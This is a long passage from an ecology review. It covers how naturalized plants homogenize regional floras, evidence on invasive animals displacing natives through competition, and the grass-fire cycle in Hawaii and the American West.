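The team mainly used a third index, the Simpson index, because the number of species per region ranged from 11 to 13,720. Suppose an island has 50 plant species, all of which also grow in a mainland region with 1,000. The Jaccard index is only 0.05, mostly because the lists differ in length. The Simpson index divides the number of shared species by the length of the shorter list, which gives 1. The Sørensen index gave similar results.

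Naturalized plants have also weakened the effect of distance on how much regional floras differ. The similarity between native floras halved with every 1,791 kilometres between two regions, but with naturalized plants included, it halved with every 2,683 kilometres. Distant regions with similar climates converged most, and regions with present or past political ties, such as having belonged to the same colonial empire, converged more than others. Australasia and many oceanic islands changed the most because their native floras were distinctive.

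The evolutionary history that floras share increased much less. Yang and colleagues measured this shared history by adding up the branches that two floras share on the evolutionary tree of plants, and found a median increase of 5.3 percent. Most native floras already had many of the same major plant groups.

Yang and colleagues did not subtract extinct natives, so their calculation matches the second row of the table. This probably affects their result little, since regions have usually gained at least ten times as many plant species as they have lost. But it means the study measures the effect of arrivals and is not evidence that the arrivals drove natives out.

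People can also make floras more alike without introducing new species. *Floristic homogenization of South Pacific islands commenced with human arrival* (Strandberg, Steinbauer and colleagues, 2024) examines fossil pollen from 15 sites on 13 islands, covering the past 5,000 years. It compares sites using the Bray–Curtis index, which takes abundance into account. For pollen percentages, the index adds up the smaller of the two sites' shares for each kind of plant. If sedges supply 50 percent of the pollen at one site and 20 percent at another, sedges add 0.2 to the total.

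Average similarity rose from 0.07 to 0.15 over the 5,000 years. The median was 0.08 for pairs in which people had settled both islands, and 0.04 for other pairs. Sedges and grasses became the most abundant plants after settlement, probably because people burned forest and opened up the land. None of the most abundant plants was an obvious introduction. The timing fits a human cause, but the settled pairs also come from later periods, when other things had changed too.

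### Why other studies find a balance

Surveys of smaller areas over shorter periods show no such clear trend. *Synthesis reveals approximately balanced biotic differentiation and homogenization* (Blowes, McGill and colleagues, 2024) combined 461 sets of repeated surveys, lasting 10 to 91 years, with 64 sets of species checklists that mostly span centuries. The data cover animals as well as plants. The most common result was no clear change, though many places became more alike and many others became less alike.

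To measure change, they divided the number of species in a whole region by the average number per site. For the two imaginary islands, this ratio starts at 200/100 = 2, falls to 300/200 = 1.5 when the aliens arrive, and ends at 280/190, or about 1.47. A falling ratio means the sites are becoming more alike.

Across all the data, the ratio fell by an average of 0.3 percent a year. Blowes and colleagues call this trend weak, but at that rate the ratio for the two islands would fall from 2 to 1.5 in about 96 years. The trend came mainly from the checklists. When the team left out every data set with only two dates, which removed all the checklists, they found a slight tendency towards differentiation that could have been due to chance.

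The results disagree partly because the comparisons have different starting points. Yang and colleagues compared present floras with floras that had no aliens at all, and most of the checklists do much the same. The repeated surveys usually began after many aliens had already spread. Britain's Countryside Survey, for example, started centuries after some of Britain's alien plants had arrived. Short surveys are also poor at detecting slow change. The 229 data sets with the most detailed records had a median length of 16 years. Over that time, a decline of 0.3 percent a year would lower the ratio by less than 5 percent.

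The size of the area studied matters too. A meta-analysis by Keck, Peller and colleagues (2025), *The global human impact on biodiversity*, drew on 2,133 publications that compared sites affected by land use, harvesting, pollution, climate change or invasive species with less affected sites. The affected sites tended to be more alike in studies of large areas and less alike in studies of small ones. Across all the studies, they were slightly less alike.

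Differentiation is not necessarily good news, because Keck and colleagues found more of it where sites had lost more species. Suppose two ponds hold the same 10 species and pollution kills a random five in each. On average, the ponds will then share two or three species, and their Jaccard index will fall from 1 to about a third. Affected sites in the meta-analysis had about 17 percent fewer species than the others.

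Studies of small areas can also miss losses that appear only across a region. Suppose each of ten forested valleys has 100 species of its own, and farmers replace all the forest with pasture that has the same 80 species everywhere. A survey of one valley would find 20 percent fewer species, but the total across all ten would fall from 1,000 to 80, a loss of 92 percent. *Tropical biodiversity loss from land-use change is severely underestimated by local-scale assessments* reports that local studies of cleared tropical land tend to miss such losses.

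On islands, homogenization is the most common finding. Matthews and colleagues collected 124 results from 24 studies of island plants and animals, but their main search was for papers that mentioned homogenization, which may have favoured that outcome. Whether communities homogenize can also depend on which islands are compared. Hawaiian bird communities, for example, have become more like one another but less like those of other Pacific archipelagos.

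The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. Alien plants have made the floras of distant regions more alike over several centuries, while over recent decades neighbouring sites have become more alike in some places and less alike in others.

### A native can remain on the list and still be scarce

A species list gives equal weight to a plant that covers a hillside and one that survives on a single ledge. Ecologists can account for abundance by calculating an "effective number of species". If p is a species' share of all the plants in a place, the effective number is 1 divided by the sum of p² across all species. For 100 equally common species, it is 100.

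Suppose an alien tree comes to make up 90 percent of the plants, while the 100 native species share the remaining 10 percent equally. The species count has risen from 100 to 101, but the effective number of species has fallen from 100 to about 1.2.

Blowes and colleagues calculated effective numbers for their 229 detailed data sets. On average, the results resembled those from simple counts, so counts may not be badly misleading about the overall trend. In some regions, however, one measure changed a lot while the other hardly changed. Finding out what has happened on a particular island therefore requires measuring abundance there.

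### Towards faster-growing trees

Arrivals and extinctions can also change what kinds of plants make up a forest. *Global functional shifts in trees driven by alien naturalization and native extinction* (Guo et al., 2026) compared 31,001 tree species using eight traits of their leaves, wood and seeds. Some trees grow quickly and use a lot of water and nutrients, while others grow slowly and build dense wood and tough leaves. The study forecasts that fast-growing species will become more dominant as more of them naturalize and slow-growing species die out.

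The groups currently differ little. About 55 percent of naturalized trees fall in the faster half of the range and about 56 percent of threatened trees in the slower half, and the group averages do not differ significantly. The forecast depends on the assumption that 771 more species will naturalize because they resemble already naturalized trees in how people use them and in the pressures they face. It also depends on the assumed extinction risk. Across the range of risks the team applied, between 2,986 and 6,028 species would die out.

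If the forecast is right, forests could grow faster at first but store less carbon in the long run, because fast-growing trees tend to die younger and release their carbon sooner. The size of this effect is unknown. The study has no data on where the trees grow together or how much of any forest each species occupies, and a statistical model filled in most of the trait values. Slow-growing alien trees may also be underrepresented among today's naturalized species because they take longer to establish. The forecast is a reason to monitor which trees make up forests, but it does not show that alien trees have already caused the shift.

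### Seeds that no longer travel

A tree can remain common for decades after losing the animals that spread its seeds. The Hawaiian lama tree (*Diospyros sandwicensis*) has large seeds, and the native birds big enough to swallow its fruit are extinct. According to the University of Hawaiʻi, introduced rats often eat and destroy the seeds. The fruits of hōʻawa, another native plant, open to expose their seeds to birds that are now extinct, then wither on the plant.

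*Species introductions shift seed dispersal potential more than extinctions* (2025) examined such changes on 120 islands in 22 archipelagos, using records of fruit-eating birds, mammals and reptiles. On average, 44 percent of the species in an island's records were introduced and 23 percent were extinct. Ground-dwelling mammals with varied diets have tended to replace flying animals with wide mouths or bills, so the animals' mouths no longer match the size of many native seeds. The study assessed which seeds animals could carry, and field studies are needed to show which ones they do carry.

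Field evidence is mixed on whether introduced birds can replace native birds as seed dispersers. *Potential disruption of seed dispersal*, a study from the Hawaiian island of Kauai, cites research in a wetter forest on Maui where introduced birds had become the main dispersers of native seeds and spread 85 percent of the native plant species. In Maui's dry forest, introduced birds mainly spread alien plants, and the native plants were failing to disperse. On Kauai itself, animals dispersed fewer seeds where a native thrush had disappeared. Introduced white-eyes spread similar plant species to the thrush, but in different proportions.

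*Introduced birds incompletely replace seed dispersal by a native frugivore* (Pejchar, 2015) compared Hawaiian forest with and without the islands' last abundant native fruit-eating bird and found a similar shortfall. Where the bird was missing, fewer seeds fell, they came from fewer species, and more of them were small. Matthews and colleagues report that on Mauritius, macaques that destroy seeds have partly replaced flying foxes that spread them. The number of mammal species could stay the same after such a replacement, but their effect on the trees would be very different.

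In the Levins model, poor seed dispersal lowers a plant's colonization rate, which can commit it to extinction even if no competitor displaces it. Plants lose seed dispersal mainly because hunting, introduced predators and other harms reduce the animals that carry their seeds, so these losses are weak evidence about competition between plants. But they show that a nearly complete plant list can include species that have stopped spreading.

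### Is sameness itself a harm?

Ecologists disagree about how much homogenization matters if no species dies out. Mark van Kleunen, the senior researcher on the 2021 study of floras, says that alien plants will continue to destroy the uniqueness of ecosystems, "making the world a less diverse place" (University of Konstanz). In their study of Britain, Thomas and Palmer instead treated alien plants as an addition to the flora.

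The second row of the two-island table shows that this question is separate from extinction. Both islands have kept all their native species and gained 100 others, and no species has been lost worldwide. Someone who cares only about which species survive would not call this a loss, but someone who values distinctive places for their own sake still would.

Sameness might also do practical harm. If the same few trees dominate many islands, a single disease could damage all their forests. Strandberg and colleagues warn that homogenization may make ecosystems less able to withstand further human pressure, and Yang and colleagues suggest that distinctive regions may appeal less to tourists. But Yang and colleagues also describe the consequences of homogenization as "largely unknown", so these harms are plausible but mostly unconfirmed.

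Added species can have practical value. Some alien trees benefit people, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, and the introduced birds in Maui's wetter forest carry most of the native plant species. People have also greatly expanded the range of some rare plants. Monterey pine (*Pinus radiata*) is native to only a small area around the Californian coast but has naturalized in many parts of the world. Alien plants can also help produce new species. Matthews and colleagues cite the York groundsel (*Senecio eboracensis*), which arose in Britain as a hybrid between a native ragwort and an alien one.

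These benefits are good reasons not to treat every arrival as damage, but they do not justify counting 100 arrivals and 10 extinctions as a gain of 90. That count treats a plant found on one island as interchangeable with a weed found on fifty. Biogeographers sometimes use a measure called weighted endemism, which divides each species' contribution by the number of places where it lives. Suppose an island starts with 100 endemic species, which give it a score of 100. If 10 of them go extinct and 100 aliens arrive, each living in 52 places including the island, the aliens add 100/52, or about 1.9. The island's score falls to 91.9, although its species count has risen by 90 percent.

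The weighted score also makes a value judgement, that a species matters more to a place if it grows in few others. This is reasonable for decisions about extinction, because if one island loses an alien, people can reintroduce it from any of the 51 other places where it grows, but they can't reintroduce an endemic once its last plants and seeds have died.

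## Have invasive animals driven others extinct by competition?

Invasive animals have driven native ones out of large areas by competing with them, sometimes within a year, but no global extinction is clearly due to competition alone. The best candidates are three geckos from islands in the Indian Ocean and a crayfish from California, and in each case predators, harvesting or building may also have contributed. Animals are a useful test of the pattern in plants because they can compete in ways that plants can't, such as chasing a rival from its shelter.

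Ecologists distinguish two kinds of competition. In exploitation, one species uses up something that another needs, and the two may never meet. In interference, one species fights the other or blocks its access to a resource, even if there is plenty for both. For example, a gecko competes by exploitation when it eats most of the insects around a lamp, and by interference when it bites its rivals until they leave.

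### Geckos that run short of insects

Since the 1930s people have accidentally carried the common house gecko (*Hemidactylus frenatus*), an Asian species, to many Pacific islands, where it meets the mourning gecko (*Lepidodactylus lugubris*). Case, Bolger and Petren (1994), in *Invasions and Competitive Displacement among House Geckos in the Tropical Pacific*, found almost nine times as many mourning geckos on buildings on islands that the house gecko had not reached as on islands that it had. This suggests that the house gecko reduces their numbers by up to 89 percent. The house gecko's share of the geckos on buildings in Hawaii and Fiji also rose between surveys done in different years.

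Islands with and without house geckos might differ in other ways, so comparing them could not establish the cause. *An Experimental Demonstration of Exploitation Competition in an Ongoing Invasion* (Petren and Case, 1996) showed that house geckos and mourning geckos eat almost the same insects and that both do better when insects are more plentiful. House geckos reduced insect numbers further than mourning geckos did. The mourning geckos then caught less food, lost condition, produced fewer young and survived less well. Fighting did not account for these effects.

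The house gecko is larger and faster than its competitor, and house geckos interfere with one another less while feeding. Their advantage was greatest where insects gathered in dense clumps, as they do around electric lights. People may therefore have helped the house gecko compete both by introducing it and by lighting their buildings.

Mourning geckos suffered more from house geckos than from one another, and had almost no effect on house geckos. Because house geckos also have so little effect on one another, the last few mourning geckos on a lit wall might not recover. Away from the lights, where insects are more scattered, house geckos should have less of an advantage. The surveys recorded a severe decline of mourning geckos on buildings, but did not record their loss from a whole island.

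### Geckos pushed out of shelter

The house gecko seems to have done more damage in the Mascarenes, the island group that includes Mauritius, Réunion and Rodrigues. Small night geckos of the genus *Nactus* have disappeared from all three main islands, and biologists consider three of the six species extinct. Until 2003, the only known survivors lived on five islets off Mauritius that house geckos had not reached.

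Cole, Jones and Harris (2005), in *The need for enemy-free space*, tested whether house geckos keep night geckos out of shelter. They built four round enclosures, three metres across, each with a central rock-filled pit where geckos could hide. They put 12 geckos of one species in each enclosure and measured how far the animals were from the pit late at night, when geckos start returning to shelter. After eight nights they rearranged the animals so that each enclosure held six of each species. The total stayed at 12, so any change was not due to extra crowding.

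Both species of night gecko ended up about twice as far from the shelter as before, while the house geckos stayed about where they had been. The house geckos stalked and bit the night geckos. Among the smaller species of night gecko, two lost toes, two lost their tails, and one was eaten by a house gecko. Size alone doesn't explain the result, because although the smaller species weighs 0.7 grams, compared with 3.0 for a house gecko, the other species weighs 3.5 grams and was also displaced.

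Cole and colleagues kept the number of animals low for ethical reasons and did not repeat the experiment with new groups. The experiment also showed only that night geckos lose their shelter, not that they die. In the wild, a gecko in the open is easier for a rat or cat to catch and more exposed to cyclones. If house geckos did eliminate night geckos, predators probably killed a large share of them.

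The history of the islands gives some idea of how much each invader contributed:

| Place | House geckos | Introduced mammals | Night geckos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunners Quoin, an islet | Absent | Brown rats, from the mid-19th century to 1995 | Survived, and increased after people removed the rats |
| Islands that both invaders reached | Present | Cats, ship rats, shrews or a mixture | Gone, except on Flat Island |
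| One crumbly outcrop on Flat Island | All around it, but not on it | Cats and ship rats, since eradicated | Survived |

Night geckos survived alongside brown rats on Gunners Quoin for more than a century. This doesn't rule out harm from other mammals, because cats and ship rats may be more dangerous to a small gecko than brown rats are.

Flat Island partly answers this objection. Cats and ship rats lived there, yet in 2003 biologists found night geckos on an outcrop of less than 0.05 hectares, about 0.02 percent of the island. Searches totalling more than 600 person-hours found house geckos everywhere else. House geckos cling to smooth surfaces with sticky toe pads, which clog with grit on the outcrop's powdery volcanic rock, while night geckos grip the rock with their claws. The outcrop is a refuge from house geckos, though its broken rock might also have offered better hiding places from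 cats and rats.

Every island in the comparison with house geckos also had introduced predators, so nobody knows whether house geckos could have eliminated the night geckos by themselves. In *Invasive night geckos outcompete local day geckos* (2011), Nik Cole rightly claimed only that the house gecko "has contributed to the loss" of night geckos on Mauritius.

Another invader is now displacing the island's day geckos. *Ecological Effects of the Invasive Giant Madagascar Day Gecko* reports that native day geckos were scarce or missing wherever the giant species lived. Residents thought the natives had taken less than 12 years to disappear. In one suburb of 1.8 square kilometres, nobody has reported any of three native species since 2009. The giant gecko drives smaller geckos away from flowers and tree sap, but it may also eat them, and the study could not separate the effects of competition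 and predation.

### Ants that replace a community within a year

Argentine ants (*Linepithema humile*) compete by both exploitation, taking food before other ants can, and interference, driving them away from it. *The Argentine ant, Linepithema humile* (Angulo, Guénard and colleagues, 2024) reports outdoor populations in 40 countries beyond the ant's native range in South America. Invading colonies can contain millions of workers in connected nests, and workers from nests hundreds of kilometres apart often don't fight one another. In a reserve in northern California, Argentine ants found food more reliably than native ants and foraged for more of the day. When both arrived at the same bait, Argentine ants drove the natives off in 60 percent of encounters.

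Most studies of the Argentine ant compare invaded ground with uninvaded ground, and the two may have differed before the invasion. Studies of invasive plants have the same problem. Naughton, Boser and colleagues (2019) avoided it in *Direct evidence of native ant displacement by the Argentine ant*. They were already surveying plots with a radius of ten metres every year on two of California's Channel Islands when Argentine ants spread into four of them. Before the invasion, those four plots had as many native species as the plots that stayed uninvaded.

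On Santa Cruz Island, the average number of native species in the three invaded plots fell from 7.1 to 1.6. In the single plot on San Clemente Island, it fell from four to one. Both declines happened within a year of the invasion. The vegetation was native and undisturbed, so habitat loss can't explain them. Some very small ants survived, including *Temnothorax andrei*, which surveyors found about as often after the invasion as before.

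These were local extinctions in small plots. Argentine ants occupied only about 2 percent of each island, and the native species still lived elsewhere. San Nicolas Island is more worrying, because it has just five native ant species and Argentine ants cover about a fifth of the land. Plots there averaged 3.4 native species without Argentine ants and 0.6 with them.

Predation explains some of the damage. In the northern California reserve, Argentine ants killed winged native queens that were trying to found colonies. *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* cites evidence from nitrogen isotopes, which show how high in the food chain an animal feeds, that Argentine ants eat more animal prey at the edge of an invasion than in places they have held for years. It argues that the ants deplete this prey by hunting. Angulo and colleagues add that at the same site the ants' place in the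 food chain later rose again, so their diet may just vary over time. Either way, counts of vanished ant species can't show how many colonies starved, lost fights or were eaten.

### Do native ants come back?

Resurveys have found everything from further losses to nearly full recovery. In *Pervasive and persistent effects of ant invasion and fragmentation* (2020), Achury, Holway and Suarez returned to 40 patches of scrub around San Diego after 21 years, using the same traps in the same places. Argentine ants had increased from 41 to 91 percent of ants caught, and the number of native workers had fallen by 77 percent. At Rice Canyon, the only patch surveyed in several different years, the number of native species caught fell from 14 to 4.

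Habitat loss had already weakened these communities. The patches are leftovers between housing estates, and their size predicted the number of native species in both surveys. Most patches did not shrink between the surveys, so new building doesn't explain the later decline. The decline could be an extinction debt, a delayed loss of species caused by the original building. Native species were also scarcer in 2017 at trapping points without Argentine ants, which fits such a debt, although the ants may have passed through those points and left.

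The army ant *Neivamyrmex californicus*, one of the missing species, lives mainly by raiding the nests of a few other ant species. One of these was common at Rice Canyon in 1996 but absent in 2017. The army ant may have disappeared because its prey did, not because it competed with Argentine ants.

In New Zealand, the Argentine ant invasion has partly collapsed by itself. *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* cites a survey of 150 sites where people had recorded the ants. They had disappeared from 40 percent of the sites after 10 to 18 years, and many of the remaining populations had shrunk from several hectares to one or two nests. According to Achury and colleagues, native ants there seem to have recovered.

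Researchers measured the recovery in Texas more thoroughly, though the invader was a different species, the red imported fire ant (*Solenopsis invicta*). In the late 1980s, researchers at a 32-hectare reserve in Austin found 16 ant species, including the fire ant, on invaded ground and 32 on uninvaded ground. Fire ants made up more than 99 percent of the ants trapped on invaded ground. Morrison (2002), in *Long-term impacts of an arthropod-community invasion by the imported fire ant*, sampled the same places in 1999, by which time fire ants had spread throughout. The number and variety of native ants in the traps had returned to the levels found on uninvaded ground in 1987. At the sites invaded first, the catch of fire ants had dropped from 4,577 to 499.

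The recovery may not have been complete. Morrison found 49 species in the reserve, seven of which had not been recorded there before. Earlier records listed 57 species, so 15 of those were missing. Some of these are hard to find, and others may have disappeared before the fire ants came. Many other insects and spiders were also far more numerous in 1999 than on uninvaded ground in 1987, which suggests that 1999 was a good year for small animals in general.

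Fire ants may also get blamed for some of the damage that people do. When researchers added fire ant colonies to one longleaf pine habitat, the abundance and number of species of other ants did not change significantly. But native ants were already doing poorly there, so the fire ants may have had few left to displace.

Some native ants survive alongside Argentine ants. The winter ant (*Prenolepis imparis*) has resisted them in northern California and sometimes displaced them, as Madrzyk, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Mutual avoidance at resources by the native winter ant*. Angulo and colleagues list other survivors, including species that live underground, forage at hotter times of day or behave submissively when they meet Argentine ants. Niche differences like these also protect native plants.

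People have removed Argentine ants from Santa Cruz Island. Island Conservation, a non-profit, reports that a search of about 10,000 acres found none. The plots there will be a good test of recovery, because researchers know which species lived in them before the invasion and most of the island still has native ants that could recolonize them.

### A crayfish that nobody saved

The sooty crayfish (*Pacifastacus nigrescens*), once common in the creeks around San Francisco Bay, is now extinct. Biologists often blame the signal crayfish (*Pacifastacus leniusculus*), a larger relative that people introduced from further north. The signal crayfish grows quickly and fights for shelter, so competition could well have contributed.

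The residents of San Francisco are as likely as the signal crayfish to have wiped out the sooty crayfish. During the nineteenth century they caught sooty crayfish for food, polluted the creeks and built over many of them. No one studied the two species together while both were alive, and the records don't show whether many sooty crayfish were left when the signal crayfish arrived.

Disease is a less likely cause of the sooty crayfish's extinction than it would be in Europe, where signal crayfish carry a plague that kills native crayfish. North American species usually survive the infection, although nobody tested the sooty crayfish. Interbreeding is another possible cause, and it is hard to rule out now that the species is extinct. In a Wisconsin lake, the invasive rusty crayfish replaced a native relative partly by hybridizing with it.

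The best living comparison to the sooty crayfish is the Shasta crayfish (*Pacifastacus fortis*), an endangered species found only in a small part of northeastern California. It matures slowly and has lost much of its range as signal crayfish moved in. Its decline makes it more plausible that signal crayfish harmed the sooty crayfish, but can't show that competition caused the sooty crayfish's extinction.

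### Mussels buried under other mussels

Zebra mussels (*Dreissena polymorpha*), which came to North America's Great Lakes from Eurasia in the 1980s, compete with native mussels through both interference and exploitation. Hundreds can attach to the shell of one native mussel and prevent the animal from opening, closing or burrowing properly. They also filter the same food from the water.

Ricciardi, Neves and Rasmussen (1998), in *Impending extinctions of North American freshwater mussels*, found that native mussels disappeared from a lake or stretch of river within four to eight years where zebra mussels exceeded about 3,000 per square metre. They estimated that the invasion had made regional extinctions ten times as frequent, and that at that rate the Mississippi basin would lose 12 percent of its native mussel species per decade.

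At that rate, about 30 percent of the species would have disappeared from the basin by now, but biologists have not recorded a loss on that scale. In the Hudson River in New York, native mussels declined steeply during the 1990s, then stabilized or began to recover while zebra mussels were still abundant. Native mussels have also survived in warm, shallow marshes beside Lake Erie, where they can burrow into soft mud and shed the zebra mussels.

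Many North American mussel species have gone extinct, mostly because of dams, silt and pollution. In 2023, the US government removed eight mussel species from its endangered list because they were extinct. The last sightings of all eight came before 1988, when zebra mussels were first found in the Great Lakes. The lack of extinctions from zebra mussels so far is only moderately reassuring, because some mussels live for decades and zebra mussels may still wipe out species that dams have already reduced to a few populations.

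### Owls, and what happens when people remove the competitor

The northern spotted owl (*Strix occidentalis caurina*) lives in old forests from British Columbia to northern California. Logging had destroyed much of its habitat by 1990, when the US government listed it as threatened. The owl kept declining after the government restricted logging on federal land, as barred owls (*Strix varia*) from eastern North America spread through its range. The barred owl is not an alien species in the usual sense, because nobody carried it west, though settlers may have helped it spread by planting trees and suppressing fires on the Great Plains.

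Barred owls are larger than spotted owls, eat a wider range of prey and live at much higher densities. They drive spotted owls from their territories and take some of the same food. To measure the effect, researchers shot barred owls in parts of five study areas in Washington, Oregon and California and left them alone in comparable parts. Wiens and colleagues reported in 2021 that spotted owls declined by 12.1 percent a year where barred owls remained, but by 0.2 percent a year where researchers had removed them.

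A population that shrinks by 12.1 percent a year halves in about five and a half years. Where barred owls were removed, the decline nearly stopped, even though both kinds of area had lost old forest and the removals did not bring any of it back. This is unusually good evidence that barred owls were causing the decline. Habitat loss also contributed, because it left the spotted owl with fewer and smaller populations when the barred owl arrived.

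Barred owls occasionally kill spotted owls and sometimes mate with them, so the experiment measured more than competition. But killing and interbreeding both seem too rare to explain a 12 percent decline. The experiment also can't separate the harm done by fighting from the harm done by eating shared prey.

In 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service adopted a plan that would allow up to about 450,000 barred owls to be killed over 30 years. Even if the plan fails, the spotted owl as a species would probably outlast its northern subspecies, because other spotted owls live further south, where barred owls are scarce or absent. The experiment shows that a competitor can push a native bird towards extinction across a large region, and that people can prevent the extinction if they act while some of the birds are still alive.

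### Is fighting more dangerous than using up food?

Interference, such as fighting over shelter, seems to come closer to displacing a species completely than competition for food does. Roughly one mourning gecko in nine remained where the house gecko mainly ate their insects. Night geckos, which the house gecko fought for shelter, survived only on rock it could not climb. However, the two cases are hard to compare because the night geckos also faced cats and rats.

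The difference has a plausible explanation. Suppose a native gecko needs at least 20 insects in a given area to maintain its numbers. An invader that reduces the insects to 15 around lamps on buildings, but only to 25 in the forest, will eliminate the native from buildings but not from the forest. An invader that attacks the native on sight could eliminate it from both, however many insects there are, but only if the invader is common everywhere and wins most of its fights.

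Plants compete largely by exploitation. If exploitation usually leaves survivors, that may help explain why so few invasive plants have eliminated native ones. But a tree that shades a seedling also blocks its access to light, much as a house gecko blocks access to a hole in the rock. The more completely an invasive plant can do this, the less reason there is to expect from the animal evidence that native plants will survive.

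### How many global extinctions are left?

Competition is a credible cause of four global extinctions among the cases above: those of the three night geckos and the sooty crayfish. But predation, harvesting or habitat loss could also explain each of them. This agrees with the Red List figures for vertebrates, in which competition was sometimes a contributing cause but never the only one.

A less strict standard would count extinctions that probably would not have happened without the competitor. The night geckos are good candidates under that standard, because their relatives survived brown rats on Gunners Quoin and both cats and ship rats on one outcrop of Flat Island. Nobody watched the three extinct species decline, so this is an inference from the survivors. There is too little evidence to judge whether the sooty crayfish meets the standard.

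The count is least reliable for small invertebrates, since most have never been assessed for the Red List. An ant that lived in one valley could have died out under an Argentine ant invasion before anyone named it. San Clemente Island has at least two native ants that live only on the southern Channel Islands and Mexico's Guadalupe Island. Naughton and colleagues warn that the Argentine ant's unchecked spread on other Channel Islands gravely threatens species like these.

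## When do invasive grasses replace whole woodlands and shrublands?

Invasive grasses can replace a woodland or shrubland when they cause fires to return before the native woody plants can mature. Ecologists call this the grass-fire cycle, and it happens mostly in dry places where fire used to be rare. The grasses also compete with the native plants for water, but many natives can live among the grass for decades if nothing burns. The cycle has transformed large areas of Hawaii and the western United States, although grasses have also taken over some shrublands with little fire.

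### How the cycle works

The ecologists Carla D'Antonio and Peter Vitousek described the cycle in *Biological Invasions by Exotic Grasses, the Grass/Fire Cycle, and Global Change* (1992). Bare soil separates desert shrubs, so a fire that starts in one often has too little fuel to reach the next. *Refining the cheatgrass–fire cycle in the Great Basin* explains that grazing and other soil disturbance help alien annual grasses invade these gaps. The grasses dry out quickly and form a continuous layer of fine fuel, which carries fire from shrub to shrub.

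Fire kills shrubs that cannot resprout, and their seedlings take years to mature. Invasive grasses regrow within a few years, take water that the seedlings need and fuel the next fire. Each fire leaves fewer woody plants and more room for grass.

Mack and D'Antonio (1998) identified 14 cases in which invasive grasses had made fires more frequent or more intense. In at least two of them, the cycle of grass invasion and fire started without any earlier disturbance.

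### A shrub that burns too soon

Suppose a shrub dies when it burns, needs 20 years to set seed, and has seeds that survive only a short time in the soil. A fire kills the adults, and the remaining seeds sprout. A second fire 10 years later kills the young shrubs before they set seed. The shrub is then gone from the site unless seeds arrive from elsewhere.

Real fires come at irregular intervals. The table assumes that fire is equally likely every year and that no seeds arrive from outside:

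| Average time between fires | Chance that the next fire comes within 20 years | Average time until the site loses the shrub |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 86 percent | 12 years |
| 40 years | 39 percent | 100 years |
| 78 years | 23 percent | 345 years |
| 200 years | 10 percent | 2,100 years |

Fire kills Wyoming big sagebrush, a shrub of the American West, and it returns only by seed from unburned plants, according to Mahood, Balch and colleagues (2025), in *Non-native grass invasion drives biodiversity loss after a single fire*. On cool, moist ground, new plants may mature in as few as 15 years. Intact sagebrush country historically took an estimated 100 to 342 years to burn an area equal to its own size. Where alien annuals dominate, that time falls to an estimated 78 years, and in some areas it may be only three to five.

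With an average of 78 years between fires across the region, the hypothetical shrub would disappear slowly. The danger is greater in places that burn repeatedly, which the regional average doesn't show.

### Do invaded areas burn more often?

Fusco, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Invasive grasses increase fire occurrence and frequency across US ecoregions*, tested the first half of the cycle for 12 grasses. They divided the land into squares 500 metres across and compared the number of fires from 2000 to 2015 in heavily invaded squares with the number in squares no more than 5 kilometres away that had no recorded invasion.

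For eight of the grasses, invaded squares were 27 to 230 percent more likely to have burned. The largest difference was for common Mediterranean grass (*Schismus barbatus*), where 16.5 percent of invaded squares burned, compared with 5 percent of the others. The team could test fire frequency for only six species, and for all six, fires were 24 to 150 percent more frequent on invaded land. Land with silk reed, a tall grass in Florida, averaged 0.87 fires in 16 years, or one every 18 years, compared with one every 42 years on nearby land without it.

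People start 84 percent of wildfires in the United States and also spread grasses along roads, so roads could explain both the grass and the fires. Fusco and colleagues therefore accounted for distance to roads, development, ecological region and vegetation type. The grasses still predicted where fires occurred and how often, but not how large they grew. The effect was modest. No grass explained more than 5.9 percent of the variation in any model, which the team attributes partly to patchy records of where the grasses grow.

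The study measured fires but not their effects on native plants. A later review, *Research gaps limit understanding of invasion‑fire cycles* (2025), concludes that researchers still need to determine how much these altered fires harm native communities, and how much the cycle drives invasions compared with climate, ignition sources and seed supply.

### Hawaiian woodland with and without fire

The best evidence on native plants comes from Hawaiʻi Volcanoes National Park, where non-native grasses invaded a woodland of ʻōhiʻa trees and native shrubs in the 1960s and 1970s. Parts of the woodland burned in 1970, and some of those burned again in 1987. The rest of the woodland never burned, so researchers can compare invaded woodland with and without fire.

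For *Long term impacts of invasive grasses and subsequent fire* (2011), D'Antonio, Hughes and Tunison resurveyed strips of land last measured 17 years earlier. In the unburned woodland, the main invasive grass had declined by about 40 percent, and native shrubs and other understory plants were still abundant. Where the woodland had burned in 1970 and turned into grassland, alien grasses still dominated after 37 years without fire, and native cover had not increased. Land that had burned twice had recovered little after 20 years.

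The contrast suggests that the grasses could not have replaced the woodland without fire, at least over a few decades. But they do compete with the native shrubs. *The response of native species to removal of invasive exotic grasses*, by D'Antonio, Hughes and colleagues, describes an experiment that began in 1991, in which they cleared the grasses from plots 20 metres square. Over the next three years, two fast-growing native shrubs grew significantly more in the cleared plots than in plots with grass. So the grasses slowed these shrubs' growth, which is much less serious than eliminating them.

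Measuring only plant growth can make a burned woodland appear to have recovered. In a later survey, *Ecosystem vs. community recovery 25 years after grass invasions and fire*, D'Antonio, Yelenik and Mack (2017) compared 11 burned plots with 10 unburned ones. In the 1990s, plants on the burned land produced about 65 percent less new growth each year than those in the unburned woodland. By 2012 the difference had disappeared.

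The new growth came mainly from the fire tree (*Morella faya*), the alien tree that Powell's team studied in Hawaii. It supplied 63 percent of the growth on the burned land, up from none in the 1990s. Native shrubs produced 20 times as much in the unburned woodland as on the burned land. The paper concludes that the native woodland will probably never recover there.

Fires in the park have become three times as frequent and 60 times as large since the early 1970s, according to the U.S. Forest Service, which attributes the increase both to grasses and to people starting more fires. Pacific RISA's *Upward expansion of fire adapted grasses along a warming tropical elevation gradient* (2024) reports that invasive grasses and shrubs cover a quarter of Hawaii's land, and that a warmer climate could bring more fire to higher ground, where most of the intact native vegetation remains.

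### Cheatgrass often takes over before the fire

Cheatgrass (*Bromus tectorum*), an annual from Eurasia, is the best-known example of the cycle. The Conversation's *Invasive grasses are fueling wildfires across the US* reports that it helped fuel the Martin Fire, which burned 435,000 acres of Nevada in 2018. But fire may matter less to the spread of cheatgrass than such events suggest.

*Fire needs annual grasses more than annual grasses need fire* (Smith, Allred and colleagues, 2023) used satellite images to map vegetation across 393,000 square kilometres of the Great Basin, the dry region between the Rocky Mountains and the Sierra Nevada. Between 1994 and 2020, alien annual grasses came to dominate 87,592 square kilometres of this region at least once. About 78 percent of that area had not burned in the previous ten years.

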